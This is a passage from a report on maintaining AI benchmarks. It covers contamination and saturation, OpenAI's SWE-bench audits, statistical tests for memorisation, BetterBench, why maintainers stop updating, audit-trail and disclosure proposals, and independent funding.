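Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, so the benchmark was close to saturation when it was released. The original fixes are also public and older than the models, so memorisation could account for part of the score even without internet access. Dan and colleagues still recommend the test for comparing weaker or cheaper systems, and they offer a subset of 51 harder tasks that separates most systems but not the top four.

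### An auditor that was also a competitor

OpenAI's models competed on both benchmarks that it audited. The Decoder suggested that the first withdrawal may have been strategic, since contamination can make rivals look better. Whatever the motive, the faults are hard to dismiss, because OpenAI reported contamination in its own models too and outsiders found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro.

The company's position could still have influenced which faults it found. In the first audit, the company selected problems that its own o3 model failed. If a problem's tests accepted o3's solution but rejected an equally good one from a competitor's model, the audit could miss that problem.

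Outsiders also had little to check because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. This limited the audits' practical use. *One to More, More to One* excluded 113 tasks but relied on OpenAI's audit for only one of them. OpenAI had been more open in 2024, when it released the annotations behind SWE-bench Verified.

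### Comparing public with fresh items

An audit can show that a model has memorised some items without showing how much this raised its score. Evaluators can estimate the increase by comparing the model's scores on the public items and on matched new ones, as Zhang and colleagues did with school arithmetic.

Suppose each set has 500 items and the model's accuracy is about 80%. If its real ability is the same on both, the standard error of the gap between the scores is:

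√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

Chance alone will produce a gap of more than 1.96 × 2.5, or about 5 points, only 5% of the time. A score of 83% on the public items and 80% on the fresh ones is therefore weak evidence of contamination, while 88% and 80% is much stronger. If contamination adds 5 points, the test will still miss it about half the time. The true gap must be about 7 points for evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

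A gap larger than 5 points still needs an explanation, and contamination is only one possibility. The fresh items may be slightly harder, which is how researchers explained the fall in accuracy on the new ImageNet test. Their answer key may also contain more errors, because fewer people have checked it. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that would otherwise score 80% loses about 4 points. Recent items may also depend on events or software that appeared after the model's training ended. Evaluators should run both sets with the same harness and settings.

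A reference model that could not have trained on the public items helps to separate these causes. Suppose it scores 4 points worse on the fresh items and the suspect model scores 12 points worse. The 4-point drop they share probably comes from harder or faulty items, which leaves 8 points to explain. If the errors are independent, the standard error of this 8-point difference is about 3.6 points, so the difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance. The reference model needs to be similar in ability to the suspect model, because harder items may affect a weaker model differently.

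Faulty items and memorised answers can also cancel each other out. Suppose a model can do 80% of the tasks, but a tenth of the public items reject correct answers. Without memorisation, it would score 72% on the public set. If memorised answers add 8 points, it scores 80% on both the public set and the comparison set, so comparing the scores reveals neither problem. Evaluators should therefore inspect the items and graders before they compare scores.

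### Checking scores against real outcomes

Even a clean benchmark may fail to predict what happens outside the test. A developer could check this by comparing a chatbot's refusal score with the share of real conversations in which it gives harmful help. If the score rises from 90% to 97% in a year while the harmful share stays the same, the test may no longer reflect actual use. Users may also have found new ways to phrase their requests, which the developer can then use to write new test items.

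Developers are in the best position to do this because they have the usage data. Industry staff told Li and colleagues in interviews that their companies relied on internal tests, user logs, feedback and attempts to provoke failures rather than on published benchmarks. These internal systems change constantly, but outsiders rarely see them.

For biological weapons and other rare catastrophes, evaluators can't wait for outcomes, so they have to use substitutes such as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices.

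### BetterBench and later reviews

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues treat maintenance as one part of a benchmark's quality in *BetterBench* (2024). They interviewed more than 20 people, including policymakers and developers, and divided a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. At least two reviewers then scored each of 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. For most of the benchmarks, the developers did not report the statistical significance of their results or make those results easy to reproduce. Stanford HAI's *What Makes A Good AI Benchmark* (2024) reports that the benchmarks scored highest on design and lowest on implementation.

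Only three of the criteria covered maintenance: a check within the last year that the code still worked, a way for users to report problems, and a named contact. A benchmark could meet all three even if a third of its tasks were broken, because the reviewers did not look for faulty items. They also did not score retirement, saying they couldn't assess it in benchmarks still in use.

A later review of 445 benchmark studies found serious methodological flaws in nearly all of them, according to The Decoder. Other researchers have checked individual benchmark items. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) lists audits of MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and several tests for agents. In one audit of database tasks, correcting the questions and answers changed the ranking of the methods tested.

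Language models have made such audits much easier. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tests in a benchmark whose tasks had already received an average of three hours of human review each. It gave 15 tasks a low rating, and Gabor judged that 13 of them had real problems. Human review is still necessary because models also raise false alarms. When engineers repaired SWE-bench Pro, they left 45 of the 200 flagged tasks unchanged because they decided the complaints were wrong. But *REAP* (2026), which regularly builds new coding tests from real use, has too many items for people to check each time, so it relies on automatic filters. Maintainers of such benchmarks could still have people inspect a random sample to estimate how many faults get past the filters.

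### Why maintainers stop updating

Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. All knew that benchmarks lose value, and several mentioned leaked data, saturation or Goodhart's law. Only one regularly updated his benchmarks. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published and treated updates as recurring work. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

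The benchmark developers cited cost and a lack of incentive. One had intended to improve his or her benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. Another needed new mental health data, which was hard to get.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why maintainers stop than for showing how many do. One in five is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. Even if the five interviewees had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 72%, and the researchers found them mainly through professional contacts and social media. The interviewees worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and none listed cyber offence or biology as a focus.

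Some of these obstacles would be easy to remove. Developers could tell a benchmark's authors when they use it and report any faults they find. Li and colleagues suggest that a public body such as NIST could collect and pass on this information.

### Audit trails and disclosure

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the items, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and how the organisers limited leaks. If some items are known to be sound, the leaderboard would also show a separate score for those.

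That second score can differ greatly from the first. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 20 of the 82 flawed ones. Its headline score is 80%, but it solved 380 of the remaining 418 tasks, or 91%. The 20 successes on flawed tasks should be checked, since the model may have remembered the answers. The 91% is probably too high, because the auditors removed flawed tasks only from those that o3 had struggled with.

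Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test without describing what the test contained, so nobody outside the company could check the result.

The Canadian government has published a broader list of what to disclose, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, as part of a series by members of the international evaluation network. At a minimum, evaluators should state:

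- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- what they measured and how
- the exact model and settings
- the limitations and statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators of agents run each task several times, report how much the results vary and release transcripts. The researchers used a language model to check transcripts from a customer-service benchmark against a set of rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which did not show up in the final accuracy scores. They also found that errors in the answer key made agents look overconfident, because the grader marked them wrong when they were confident and right.

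Full disclosure would reveal hidden test items, because the transcripts contain them. The Canadian guidance suggests giving different audiences different levels of detail. For a hidden biology test, the public could see the number of items inspected, the types of fault and the score on the items without faults. A trusted government institute could see the items and transcripts, and the developer could get enough detail to fix dangerous failures. The public would still have to trust the institute, but would no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

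### Who should run and pay for upkeep

A benchmark's original authors know it best, but academics advance their careers more by publishing new papers than by repairing old benchmarks. Developers have the money, the strongest models for finding faults and the data on real use, but they also gain or lose from the results. Companies such as Scale AI can pay for repairs, but they sell services to the developers whose models they rank, and their reputation depends on the benchmark's quality. Government institutes have a smaller commercial interest, though their budgets and priorities can change with the government.

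This work costs little compared with training a leading model. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 404 hours of engineers' time on SWE-bench Pro would cost about $40,000, excluding computing, the project team's own work and earlier rounds of repair. Virologists would cost more per hour and be harder to find. Even so, several developers could maintain a small set of important safety tests through a shared fund.

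Developer funding is less of a problem when developers don't control the testing. They could pay a fixed fee whatever the results, while an independent body chose the tests and auditors and published the findings without needing their approval. OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath shows the risk of giving a funder control, since Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. The independent body would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so the funding agreement would have to guarantee that access in advance.

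Independence also matters when a developer chooses which scores to report. A company can add a benchmark when its model leads and call it outdated when a competitor catches up, so its selection can mislead even if every published score is correct. Reporting on a fixed list of tests for each release would make omissions visible. The list would have to change as tests become less informative, so an independent body should decide on changes before it sees the next model's scores.

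The same body could set the conditions for retiring a test when it launches it. It might retire a hacking benchmark once any model solves 90% of the items that auditors have confirmed are sound, and run the old and new tests together for several months so that their scores can be compared. BetterBench recommends archiving a retired benchmark's data, code and documentation and clearly marking it as retired. For a weapons test, the archive would have to stay private. Old refusal tests can still help spot sudden declines, since a model that once refused 99% of the requests and now refuses 80% may have lost a safeguard.
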